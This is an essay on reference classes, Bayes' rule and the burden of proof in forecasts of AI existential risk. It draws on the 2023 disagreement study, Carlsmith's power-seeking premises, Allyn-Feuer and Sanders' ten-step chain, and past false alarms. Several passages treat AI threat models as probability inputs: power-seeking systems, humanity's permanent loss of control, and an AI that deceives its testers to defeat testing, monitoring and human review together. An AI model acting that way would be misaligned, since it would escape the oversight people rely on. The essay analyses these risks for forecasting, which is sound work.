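# Reference classes and the burden of proof in forecasting risks from transformative technology

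## The maxim about extraordinary claims and the terms needed to apply it

Reference class forecasting means predicting how a case will turn out from the record of cases like it. An insurer does this when it prices a new driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers. The method is harder to use on a technology with no close precedent, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most debated example. Some researchers think AI could end or displace humanity this century. Others think that very unlikely, and each side tends to put the burden of proof on the other.

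In a study from the spring of 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups of eleven people for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median answer was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (generalists with top records in tournaments on short-range questions). Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so for them it was the claim that humans would rapidly go extinct. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, so for them it was the claim that humanity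 would be safe.

The history of the maxim and the arithmetic behind it suggest that neither group misunderstood it.

### Where the maxim comes from

The idea predates everyone who usually gets credit for it. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, lists printed versions going back to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". The first careful treatment came forty years later, in David Hume's essay on miracles.

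In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748; edition of 1910), Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". When someone reports a miracle, he argued, the listener should ask whether it would be stranger for the event to have happened or for the witness to be lying or mistaken, and should reject the stranger possibility. Hume kept this rule for violations of the laws of nature and was less strict about events that merely lie outside the listener's experience. His example was an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume held that the prince "reasoned justly", but the prince was wrong because all his experience of water came from a warm climate and the reports concerned a cold one. So a person can count past cases honestly, arrive at a very low probability, and still miss something true because the new case falls outside the range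 of the old ones.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed the idea in terms of probability. He wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; translation of 1902) that the more extraordinary the event, "the greater the need of its being supported by ...". According to Big Think, the Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy reworded this in 1899 to say that the weight of evidence must be proportioned to the strangeness of the claim. Writers often credit Flournoy's wording to Laplace.

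The modern slogan dates from the 1970s. Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who studied claims of the paranormal, wrote in a 1975 letter that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". Daniel Loxton quotes the letter in Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012). Truzzi compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands last Saturday with one who saw two men floating in the air. The astronomer Carl Sagan changed "proof" to "evidence" in the *Washington Post* in December 1977, and his book *Broca's Brain* and television series *Cosmos* made the sentence famous. Loxton dates Sagan's line in *Broca's Brain* to 1974, but the book came out in 1979, so on present evidence Truzzi's version appeared first.

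Loxton also found that believers used the maxim as readily as doubters. In 1911 Joseph Rinn, a friend of Houdini who exposed spirit mediums, told the *Washington Post* that "wonderful phenomena demand wonderful evidence". In the same year James Coates published a book in favour of spirit photography, in which he wrote that extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence and offered to supply it. Rinn and Coates agreed on which claim was extraordinary but differed over whether anyone had met the standard, whereas the forecasters of 2023 had not yet agreed on which claim was extraordinary.

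### How much evidence a given starting probability demands

To apply the maxim, one needs to measure how extraordinary a claim is by its starting probability (also called the prior), which is the probability a person gives to the claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. An extraordinary claim is one whose starting probability is very low. Truzzi wrote more narrowly in 1976 of claims with revolutionary implications for established science, but a claim can be very improbable without threatening any law of nature.

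The rule that connects a starting probability to evidence is Bayes' rule, and Laplace stated it as the sixth principle of his essay. Take the possible causes of something a person has observed. For each cause, multiply its starting probability by the probability of the observation if that cause were at work. The probability of one cause after the observation is its own product divided by the sum of all the products. When there are only two possibilities, that a claim is true or that it is false, one can write the rule out for each and divide the first by the second. The sums cancel and leave a much simpler formula:

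**odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a delivery firm loses one parcel in 1,000, and a customer's tracking page reports that hers is lost. The page reports every lost parcel as lost, but it also wrongly reports one in 100 safe parcels as lost, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The report raises the odds that her parcel is lost from 1 to 999 to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. It is good evidence of a loss, but the parcel is still probably on its way. To reach roughly even odds, she would need a page that wrongly reports only one in 1,000 safe parcels as lost, which would give a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

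A customer of a firm that loses one parcel in ten might receive the same message, with the same error rate of one in 100. His odds that the parcel is lost start at 1 to 9 and rise to 100 to 9, or about 92%. Both customers have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but this one should ask for a refund, while the other should still expect the parcel.

The same arithmetic gives the price of belief for any starting probability:

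| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 171 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1,881 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 18,981 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 million | about 19 million |

Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can together support an extraordinary claim. Likelihood ratios multiply when the evidence is independent, so three pieces with a ratio of 10 each are as strong as one piece with a ratio of 1,000. Two witnesses who have agreed on a story count as roughly one. The geologist David Deming argued in 2016 that "extraordinary evidence" should mean a sufficient amount of evidence, not evidence of some special quality. He also complained that the maxim can protect orthodoxy. Under the formula, this happens when someone sets the starting probability too low. A probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever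 the evidence, and an absurdly low one stays close to zero for a very long time. Laplace himself thought some things "so extraordinary that nothing can balance their improbability", as Skepticblog quotes him.

Expressed as odds, the 2023 concerned group's median of 20% is 1 to 4, and the sceptics' median of 0.12% is about 1 to 832. The median sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 in favour of catastrophe to reach the concerned group's figure, and the median concerned participant would need equally strong evidence in favour of survival to reach the sceptics' figure. The formula does not determine which group should change its forecast.

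The maxim does not provide a starting probability. Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence required once somebody has supplied that probability, but the probability itself has to come from somewhere else. Laplace came close to acknowledging this when he defined "extraordinary". People sort possible events into classes, he wrote, and "we regard as extraordinary those classes which include a very small number". In his example, one urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black, and someone draws the white ball. Another holds a million numbered balls, and someone draws number 475,813. Each draw has a probability of one in a million, yet only the white ball seems extraordinary, because people sort the first urn's balls into just two classes, white and black, but see no reason to set any number in the second urn apart.

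The sorting changes what testimony can establish. Suppose a witness reports correctly nine times out of ten. If she announces the white ball, the likelihood ratio is 9, since a mistaken witness looking at a black ball can only say "white", and the probability that the ball is white rises to about 1 in 111,000. If she announces number 475,813, the likelihood ratio is about nine million, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 999,999 wrong numbers and would be very unlikely to name this one. The report is then 90% likely to be true. This also answers an objection from the theologian William Lane Craig, who thinks it unfair to hold miracles to the maxim when people accept a stranger's word that he won the lottery. The strength of a report as evidence depends on how easily it could have arisen if it were false. An error seldom produces a particular published winning number, but a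 person hoping to impress his friends can say "I won" without having a ticket.

A claim can be startling without being improbable. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example of Julius Caesar's last breath. Most people are surprised to hear that they regularly inhale molecules from it, but the size of a breath and the size of the atmosphere are enough to show that they do. They are surprised because they have never done the calculation. The death of everyone on Earth is also shocking to contemplate, but neither that shock nor the comfort of assuming that things will go on as before is a measure of its starting probability.

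### Reference classes, and the outside and inside views

A starting probability usually comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that somebody takes to resemble the present one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a founder who says that her company will be the next Google. There are a great many startups, perhaps millions, and almost none of them became anything like Google, even when their founders expected it. The base rate is therefore tiny, and the founder has to say what distinguishes her company from theirs. Karnofsky thinks that people who react to a claim with "that's too wild" are usually reasoning in the same way, from a simple and often oversimplified view of the matter that makes the claim seem very unlikely.

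Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case itself. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the distinction with Amos Tversky, illustrated it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. After about a year of steady progress, he asked the members to write down how long they would need to finish a draft. Their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that around 40% had never finished, and that he could recall none that had finished in under seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on, and finishing the curriculum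 took another eight years.

The story is useful because Fox had both kinds of knowledge but had not connected them. His own written estimate, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as everyone else's. A forecaster can also use the two views in sequence, starting with the base rate and then adjusting the probability up or down based on the particulars of the case, such as Fox's remark about the team's abilities.

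The outside view has a good record for projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) examined 258 large transport projects and found that about nine in ten had cost more than planned, with an average overrun of 28%. Because the errors are so consistently in one direction, a planner can correct for them by adding the typical overrun of the class to the project's estimate. There is also evidence from short-range geopolitical forecasting. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for base rates, improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11%. The training also covered several other techniques, so we can't attribute the whole gain to base rates.

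Both records rest on large numbers of finished cases, and the geopolitical questions typically resolved within months. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of one-off events many decades away. Fox also had an obvious class to compare the team with, because he had watched a number of other curriculum teams. Any case belongs to many classes, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem, and a machine more capable than its makers belongs to several with very different base rates. Advice to "take the outside view" is sound as far as it goes, but the sceptics of 2023 and the concerned group had each taken a different outside view.

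### Two burdens of proof

"Burden of proof" has two meanings, and people arguing about risk often switch between them. The evidential burden is how much evidence a claim needs before anyone should believe it, and it follows from the starting probability in the way just described. The decision burden is about who must make their case before an action is allowed or forbidden. For example, a developer might have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, or a regulator might have to show that it is dangerous before stopping it. The decision burden depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as on the probabilities, which is why a court wants stronger proof for a long sentence than for a night in custody, even when the question of fact is the same. A person can therefore think a harm very improbable and still want precautions against it. One sceptic quoted by Rosenberg and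 colleagues saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The sceptic agreed with the concerned group about what a forecast of that size would justify, without moving towards the group's own forecast.

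## Stating both sides' claims precisely

"AI could destroy humanity" and "humanity will be fine" are both too vague to have a starting probability. Each side first has to specify an outcome, a date and any conditions. Changing any of the three can shift a forecast more than most evidence would.

The outcome matters because some catastrophes are much harder to bring about than others. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for a million years. When they asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate rose from about 0.1% to 1%. The date also matters. Many of the sceptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, though not this century. "AI will one day outmatch us" is therefore compatible with "AI will not wipe us out by 2100", although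 people often argue as if it weren't.

The conditions of a claim are the easiest part to lose when restating it. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A reader might assign that claim a 90% probability but see only a 10% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence in time to cause a catastrophe by 2100. She should then put the risk from superintelligence by that date at 9%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the book's claim about danger from its call for an international treaty to stop development. The case for the treaty also requires that it be the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now, and Yudkowsky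 and Soares argue for these two claims far less fully.

The two sides' claims are clearest when they share an outcome and a date, with one side claiming that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the other that it will not. The two probabilities must then add up to one, so at most one of the claims can be very improbable.

### Five meanings of "extraordinary"

A person who calls a claim extraordinary may mean that events of that kind are rare, that no such event has happened before, that the consequences would be enormous, that the claim contradicts a well-supported theory, or that most experts reject it. Only some of these are reasons to give the claim a low starting probability.

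The plainest reason to doubt a claim is that it describes a rare event. If a friend says lightning struck her house last night, a listener doubts it at first because lightning strikes few houses on any one night. A conflict with theory can lower the claim's probability much further, because all the evidence for the theory counts against the claim. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues expected an error, since a century of experiments supported relativity, and in 2012 the team traced the result mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

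A lack of precedent is weaker evidence against an event than it looks. In June 1969 nobody had walked on the Moon, but it was quite probable that somebody would within a year, because Apollo 10 had just rehearsed almost everything except the landing. The absence of past cases counts against an event only if the event had many chances to happen and didn't. People have never lived alongside machines far more capable than themselves, so the lack of precedent counts against neither catastrophe nor safe coexistence.

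Enormous consequences do not make a claim less likely to be true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, recall that Ari Allyn-Feuer wrote on 24 January 2020 that the new coronavirus in Wuhan had a significant chance of killing tens of millions of people. The size of that possible toll was no evidence about how easily the virus spread. Very large disasters are often rarer than small ones, and in that case their rarity lowers the probability, while their consequences affect the decision burden.

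How much experts' rejection counts against a claim depends on how good their judgment is on that kind of question. Most geologists wrongly rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift from 1912 until the 1960s. If experts dismiss a claim because such events are rare, a forecaster who has already started from the base rate shouldn't lower the probability again on their authority, because that would count the same reason twice. Experts on AI disagree, so this meaning doesn't help either side much.

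Debaters rarely say which meaning they intend. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into stated and unstated premises. About 96% of the arguments had at least one unstated premise. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, called it implausible that an uncontrollable superintelligence would suddenly appear and wipe people out, partly because jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. The models supplied the unstated premise that AI safety will develop much as safety did in other complex technologies. This part of LeCun's case depends on that comparison, which a listener need not accept even if they agree that extinction by AI would be unprecedented and terrible.

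Truong and colleagues then paired 26 optimistic arguments about existential risk with 43 pessimistic ones, and used the models to find the earliest point at which each pair conflicted. Of the 1,072 pairs that disagreed, 37% first conflicted over causation, 27% over a forecast, 17% over a definition and only 1% over a moral judgment. Definitions made up less than 4% of the premises, so they started disputes nearly five times as often as their number would suggest. The percentages are rough, because the same 69 arguments recur across all the pairs, and the models inferred unstated premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent. The categories also overlap. LeCun said that design can control how AI behaves, while Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, said that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models labelled this a conflict of fact, though both men were making forecasts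 about systems that nobody has built.

### Default-success and default-failure

The sceptics of 2023 argued that extinction would require a long chain of events. Somebody has to build an AI that surpasses people in every relevant way, the AI has to acquire goals that lead it to harm them, society has to fail to stop it, and it has to reach every survivor. They considered each step doubtful, and three of them named the length of the chain as their main disagreement with the other group. The concerned participants instead listed what has to go right to avoid extinction. People have to find a way to give a very capable system safe goals, the goals have to hold up in situations that weren't in its training, and somebody has to prevent everyone else from releasing an unsafe system. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, called this way of reasoning "default-failure" and the sceptics'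 way "default-success".

The estimated probability of extinction depends heavily on whether extinction or survival is assumed to require every step. Suppose there are four independent steps, each with an even chance. The probability of extinction is about 6% if extinction requires all four, and about 94% if survival does. In both cases, listing more steps makes the outcome the author argues for look more likely, so the length of the list proves little until the author shows that missing one step would lead to the other outcome.

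The real situation probably mixes the two. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI far more capable than people exists by 2100, and that humanity has three safeguards against it, each with a 90% chance of working. If humanity needs all three, as a dyke needs every stretch to hold, at least one fails 27% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is about 22%. If any one is enough, as one engine is enough to land a twin-engine airliner, all three fail only once in 1,000 times and the risk is 0.08%. Two people could therefore agree on when the technology will arrive and how good each safeguard is, and still end up about as far apart as the two groups in 2023, because they disagree about whether the safeguards back each other up. These inputs are invented, and neither group reached its forecast this way.

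Backups also have to fail independently. An AI able to deceive its testers might defeat testing, monitoring and human review together. If we add a 2% chance of such a common failure to the separate ones, the 0.08% rises to about 1.7%. A sceptic who relies on several layers of protection therefore has to argue that no single cause could remove them all. If a concerned forecaster treats every layer as essential, they have to argue that the other layers couldn't make up for the loss of any one.

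### A chain of ten steps to transformative AI

The most explicit chain of probabilities on the sceptical side covers only the arrival of the technology, not catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They defined transformative AI strictly, as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they required it to be in wide use by 2043. They gave each of ten steps a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each row.

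| Step by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
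| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the obvious objection to their own method, writing that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 60% give 0.6%. They named two ways such a chain can come out too low, and denied making either mistake.

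The first error is to use a step's ordinary probability where the method calls for its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. If two steps each have a 50% chance on their own, but the second has a 90% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 45%. Multiplying the two ordinary probabilities would give 25%. In this chain, the most likely reason for several steps to succeed together is AI that speeds up research. An AI good enough to pass the early steps might help design chips, robots and better training methods, which would make several later steps easier. The estimate allows for some of this by assuming, for example, that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's, but its authors doubted that AI would rapidly accelerate progress in hardware. If the first five steps had probabilities of 80%, 70%, 40%,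 80% and 75% and the rest were unchanged, the product would be about 5%, more than twelve times their figure.

The other mistake is to leave out alternative routes. For example, in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%. He had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him an even chance at each. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the method was flawed because a candidate strong enough to survive the first few stages probably had a better than even chance at the next. Yudkowsky calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had chosen broad steps that any route would have to include. This is mostly fair for their strict definition, since an AI can hardly do nearly all physical work without robots.

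It is less fair as an argument about danger, and they said so. An AI would need to design only one weapon capable of ending human life, so its hourly cost would hardly matter. Dropping the steps on cost, robots and mass production from their table leaves about 9%. That figure is crude, because their later probabilities assumed that AI would also be cheap, and it is the chance of a capability, not of anyone's death. But it shows that a forecast of under 1% for transformative AI by 2043 does not mean the danger by then is also under 1%.

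More than three years later, we can partly check a few of the steps. Algorithms have advanced quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks, the best model went from about 126 in March 2023 to 167 in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing to the psychologist Steven Pinker after the release of GPT-6, points out that the same models have improved at translation, sonnets and political forecasting together, often without special training in each. Investors have also spent heavily on chips. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts trillions of dollars of investment in AI, though he regards it as a bubble built on hardware that quickly loses its value. Wars, pandemics and depressions had not derailed the industry by October 2026, but most of the period to 2043 remains. If those three risks are spread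 evenly over the years, the chance of avoiding them all has risen only from 60% to about 65%.

None of this refutes the estimate. Treating the algorithms as certain gives 0.7%, and also granting fast learning gives 1.7%. Granting the third step as well brings the product to about 10%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on that step, which concerns the cost of running an AI that can do a person's work. Its 16% probability comes from comparing today's chips with an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

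### Chains that end in catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%) and people will have strong incentives to do so (80%). The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%). The last three are that some of the flawed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage (65%), that this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control (40%), and that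 the loss will amount to an existential catastrophe (95%). The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A concerned author can therefore reason in the sceptics' style without ending up near zero. The disagreement is mostly about the third, fourth and fifth premises, which concern whether safe systems are hard to build and whether anyone could correct the unsafe ones. Suppose two people agree completely on whether the technology is coming. If one gives these three premises probabilities of 70%, 85% and 70%, the product of all the premises is about 21%. If the other gives them 10%, 20% and 10%, it is about 0.1%.

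David Thorstad, also a philosopher, invokes the maxim directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that once AI can improve AI, each generation will produce a better one more quickly, until machines far exceed human intelligence. Thorstad calls this extraordinary because it requires growth to stay very fast for a long time, which seldom happens, and he thinks its defenders have not met the heavy burden of proof this creates. He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, physical resources are limited, and huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

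Ideas do get harder to find, but research done by AI could still speed up. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled roughly 20 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of transistors. If AI systems did the research, progress would supply more researchers, and growth would speed up as long as each doubling of total effort yielded more than one doubling of research capacity. If it yielded two, each doubling of capacity would take about 70% as long as the one before, whereas if it yielded only half a doubling, each would take twice as long. Nobody knows the figure for AI research done mainly by AI. The chip data give some reason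 to think it could be above one, but Thorstad's bottlenecks, such as experiments that take a fixed time to run, could keep it below.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on the other side. He argues that the "default hypothesis" is that each generation of models will be better than the last. He grants that improvement will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling just below human ability. I find this persuasive as a reply to someone who expects progress to stop soon, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, who doubts that improvement will accelerate, not that it will continue. Carlsmith's premises don't include an intelligence explosion either, so his argument would still stand if the singularity hypothesis were false.

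El Louadi tests a similar chain, from intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment (an AI with goals that lead it to kill people), against the record of 2023 to 2025. He finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. His record ends in November 2025, so it omits the events of 2026. The weight of these absences depends on how surprising they would be if the claim were true. The forecasts he criticises placed the catastrophe within the following decade, so they also implied that it would not have happened by 2025, and its absence gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. The lack of early signs, such as AI that steadily improves itself, is better evidence against a forecast that they would already have appeared.

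### Whether a forecast of safety needs extraordinary evidence

People concerned about the risk can also appeal to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They can argue that a forecast giving humanity a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe is extremely confident, so it needs extraordinary evidence too.

How much evidence a forecaster needs to become 99.9% confident of safety depends on the probability of catastrophe she starts with. If she starts at 50%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 in favour of safety. If she starts at 20%, she needs a ratio of about 250, and if she starts at 0.1%, she needs no further evidence. An airline passenger who is more than 99.9% sure that tomorrow's flight will land safely isn't making an extraordinary claim, because the record of millions of past flights supports it.

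The demand for extraordinary evidence of safety was reasonable in the case of the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the loss of the *Challenger* in 1986, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 had failed. A forecaster who started from that rate would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4,200 to reach the managers' figure, and the 24 successful shuttle flights before the accident provided far less. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

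*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gives a further reason to distrust very confident forecasts that rest on a chain of reasoning. It points out that the argument behind a tiny probability may be wrong, and that the chance of this is often much larger than the probability the argument gives. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, six times the original figure. The same correction applies to a concerned forecaster whose argument gives a 99% chance of doom. If that argument also has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would again be 10% if it is, the chance of survival rises from 1% to more than 5%.

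The airline passenger mostly avoids this problem because her confidence comes from a long record of similar flights. A sceptic who wants to start from 0.1% needs a comparable record for AI and has to show that it contains the right past cases.

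## The reference classes each side uses and the rates they give

To calculate a base rate from past cases, a forecaster has to choose which cases to count, what outcome to look for and what period to cover. The sceptics and the concerned group made different choices. Even within a single reference class, changing one of these choices can change the rate by a factor of a hundred.

### Humanity's survival so far

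The longest record a sceptic can use is humanity's own survival. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to estimate how high the risk from natural causes could have been. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, and at 1 in 14,000, about one chance in a million. The true rate is therefore probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

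Over the roughly 74 years to the end of 2100, the two limits drawn from *Homo sapiens* alone, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 a year, give extinction probabilities of about 0.5% and 0.085%. The limit drawn from the whole genus, 1 in 870,000 a year, gives less than 0.01%. The highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species, which comes from fossils, would give 0.013%, well below both *Homo sapiens* limits and somewhat above the genus limit. Even the sceptics' median forecast for AI alone, 0.12%, is probably higher than the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural hazards combined.

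Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so our record of survival might make the risk of extinction look lower than it is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If the risk were high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have developed it quickly, so their histories would be short. Our history of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence that the risk is low. In their simplest model, correcting for this effect raises the upper limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The correction could be much larger only if science almost never develops early, which they find implausible.

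However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that the limits cover only dangers that earlier people also faced. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their highest limit. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the same 10% test rules out only yearly risks above about 2.8%. A yearly risk of that size would give an 88% chance of extinction by 2100. Surviving the nuclear age so far is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is low, and there is no record at all for AI more capable than people.

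Sceptics can still learn something from the class about how hard it is to wipe people out. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. It also warns that future weapons may be able to do more damage than today's.

### Predicted disasters that never came

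A second reference class used by sceptics consists of earlier alarms. One sceptic in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, given the alias Blake, listed the "population bomb", the Halley's Comet scare, the Y2K computer bug and nuclear war, but granted that it was too early to judge the last. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and in 1910 some people feared that gas from the comet's tail would poison the air. Blake thought such theories usually fail because the world is more complicated than the people who devise them realise.

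Without nuclear war, the rate is zero disasters in three warnings, which is a small sample. Even if half of all such warnings were right, three in a row would turn out false one time in eight. A sceptic would need about 2,500 independent warnings, all of them false, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.12%.

The list also consists of warnings that people remember because they failed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Adding that case means one warning in four came true. For warnings of extinction, though, the rate has to be zero however many cases anyone adds, because nobody would be alive to compile the list if one had come true.

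Y2K is the hardest case to score. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. People who had worked on the repairs said their work had prevented more. But countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent comparatively little and did not suffer much more. However, those countries also benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already fixed, and some relied less on old systems.

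The Y2K fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and produced more than 150 wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The predicted collapse of power grids and banks was probably never likely, and engineers could have left many of the smaller faults until something broke. So Y2K was partly a false alarm and partly a success for preparation. That success supports the sceptics' view that people respond to danger in time, but it is no reason to ignore the next warning.

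Some participants used reference classes of arguments rather than disasters. Stella, a member of the concerned group, acknowledged that long chains of reasoning that use vague terms and lack direct evidence are often wrong. Karnofsky mentions the many people throughout history who have claimed that their own cause was hugely important, most of whom must have been mistaken. He thinks the remedy is to compare the quality of the arguments. Nobody has properly counted the cases in either class, so there is no rate for either.

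### Past over-optimism about AI

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the field began. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That year the mathematician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more likely than not before the end of the century. None of the three predictions came true by its date.

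A larger sample supports the same conclusion. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'.

The popular story that people have always expected AI to arrive soon is exaggerated. Karnofsky reports that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, reviewed past forecasts and found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the early failures. The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial tasks. Even the well-known forecasts of the first period were often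 less bold than later retellings suggest. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky later disputed the quotation. Karnofsky concludes that there was one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI. The review deserves some caution because, as Karnofsky acknowledges in *AI Timelines*, no outside experts checked it.

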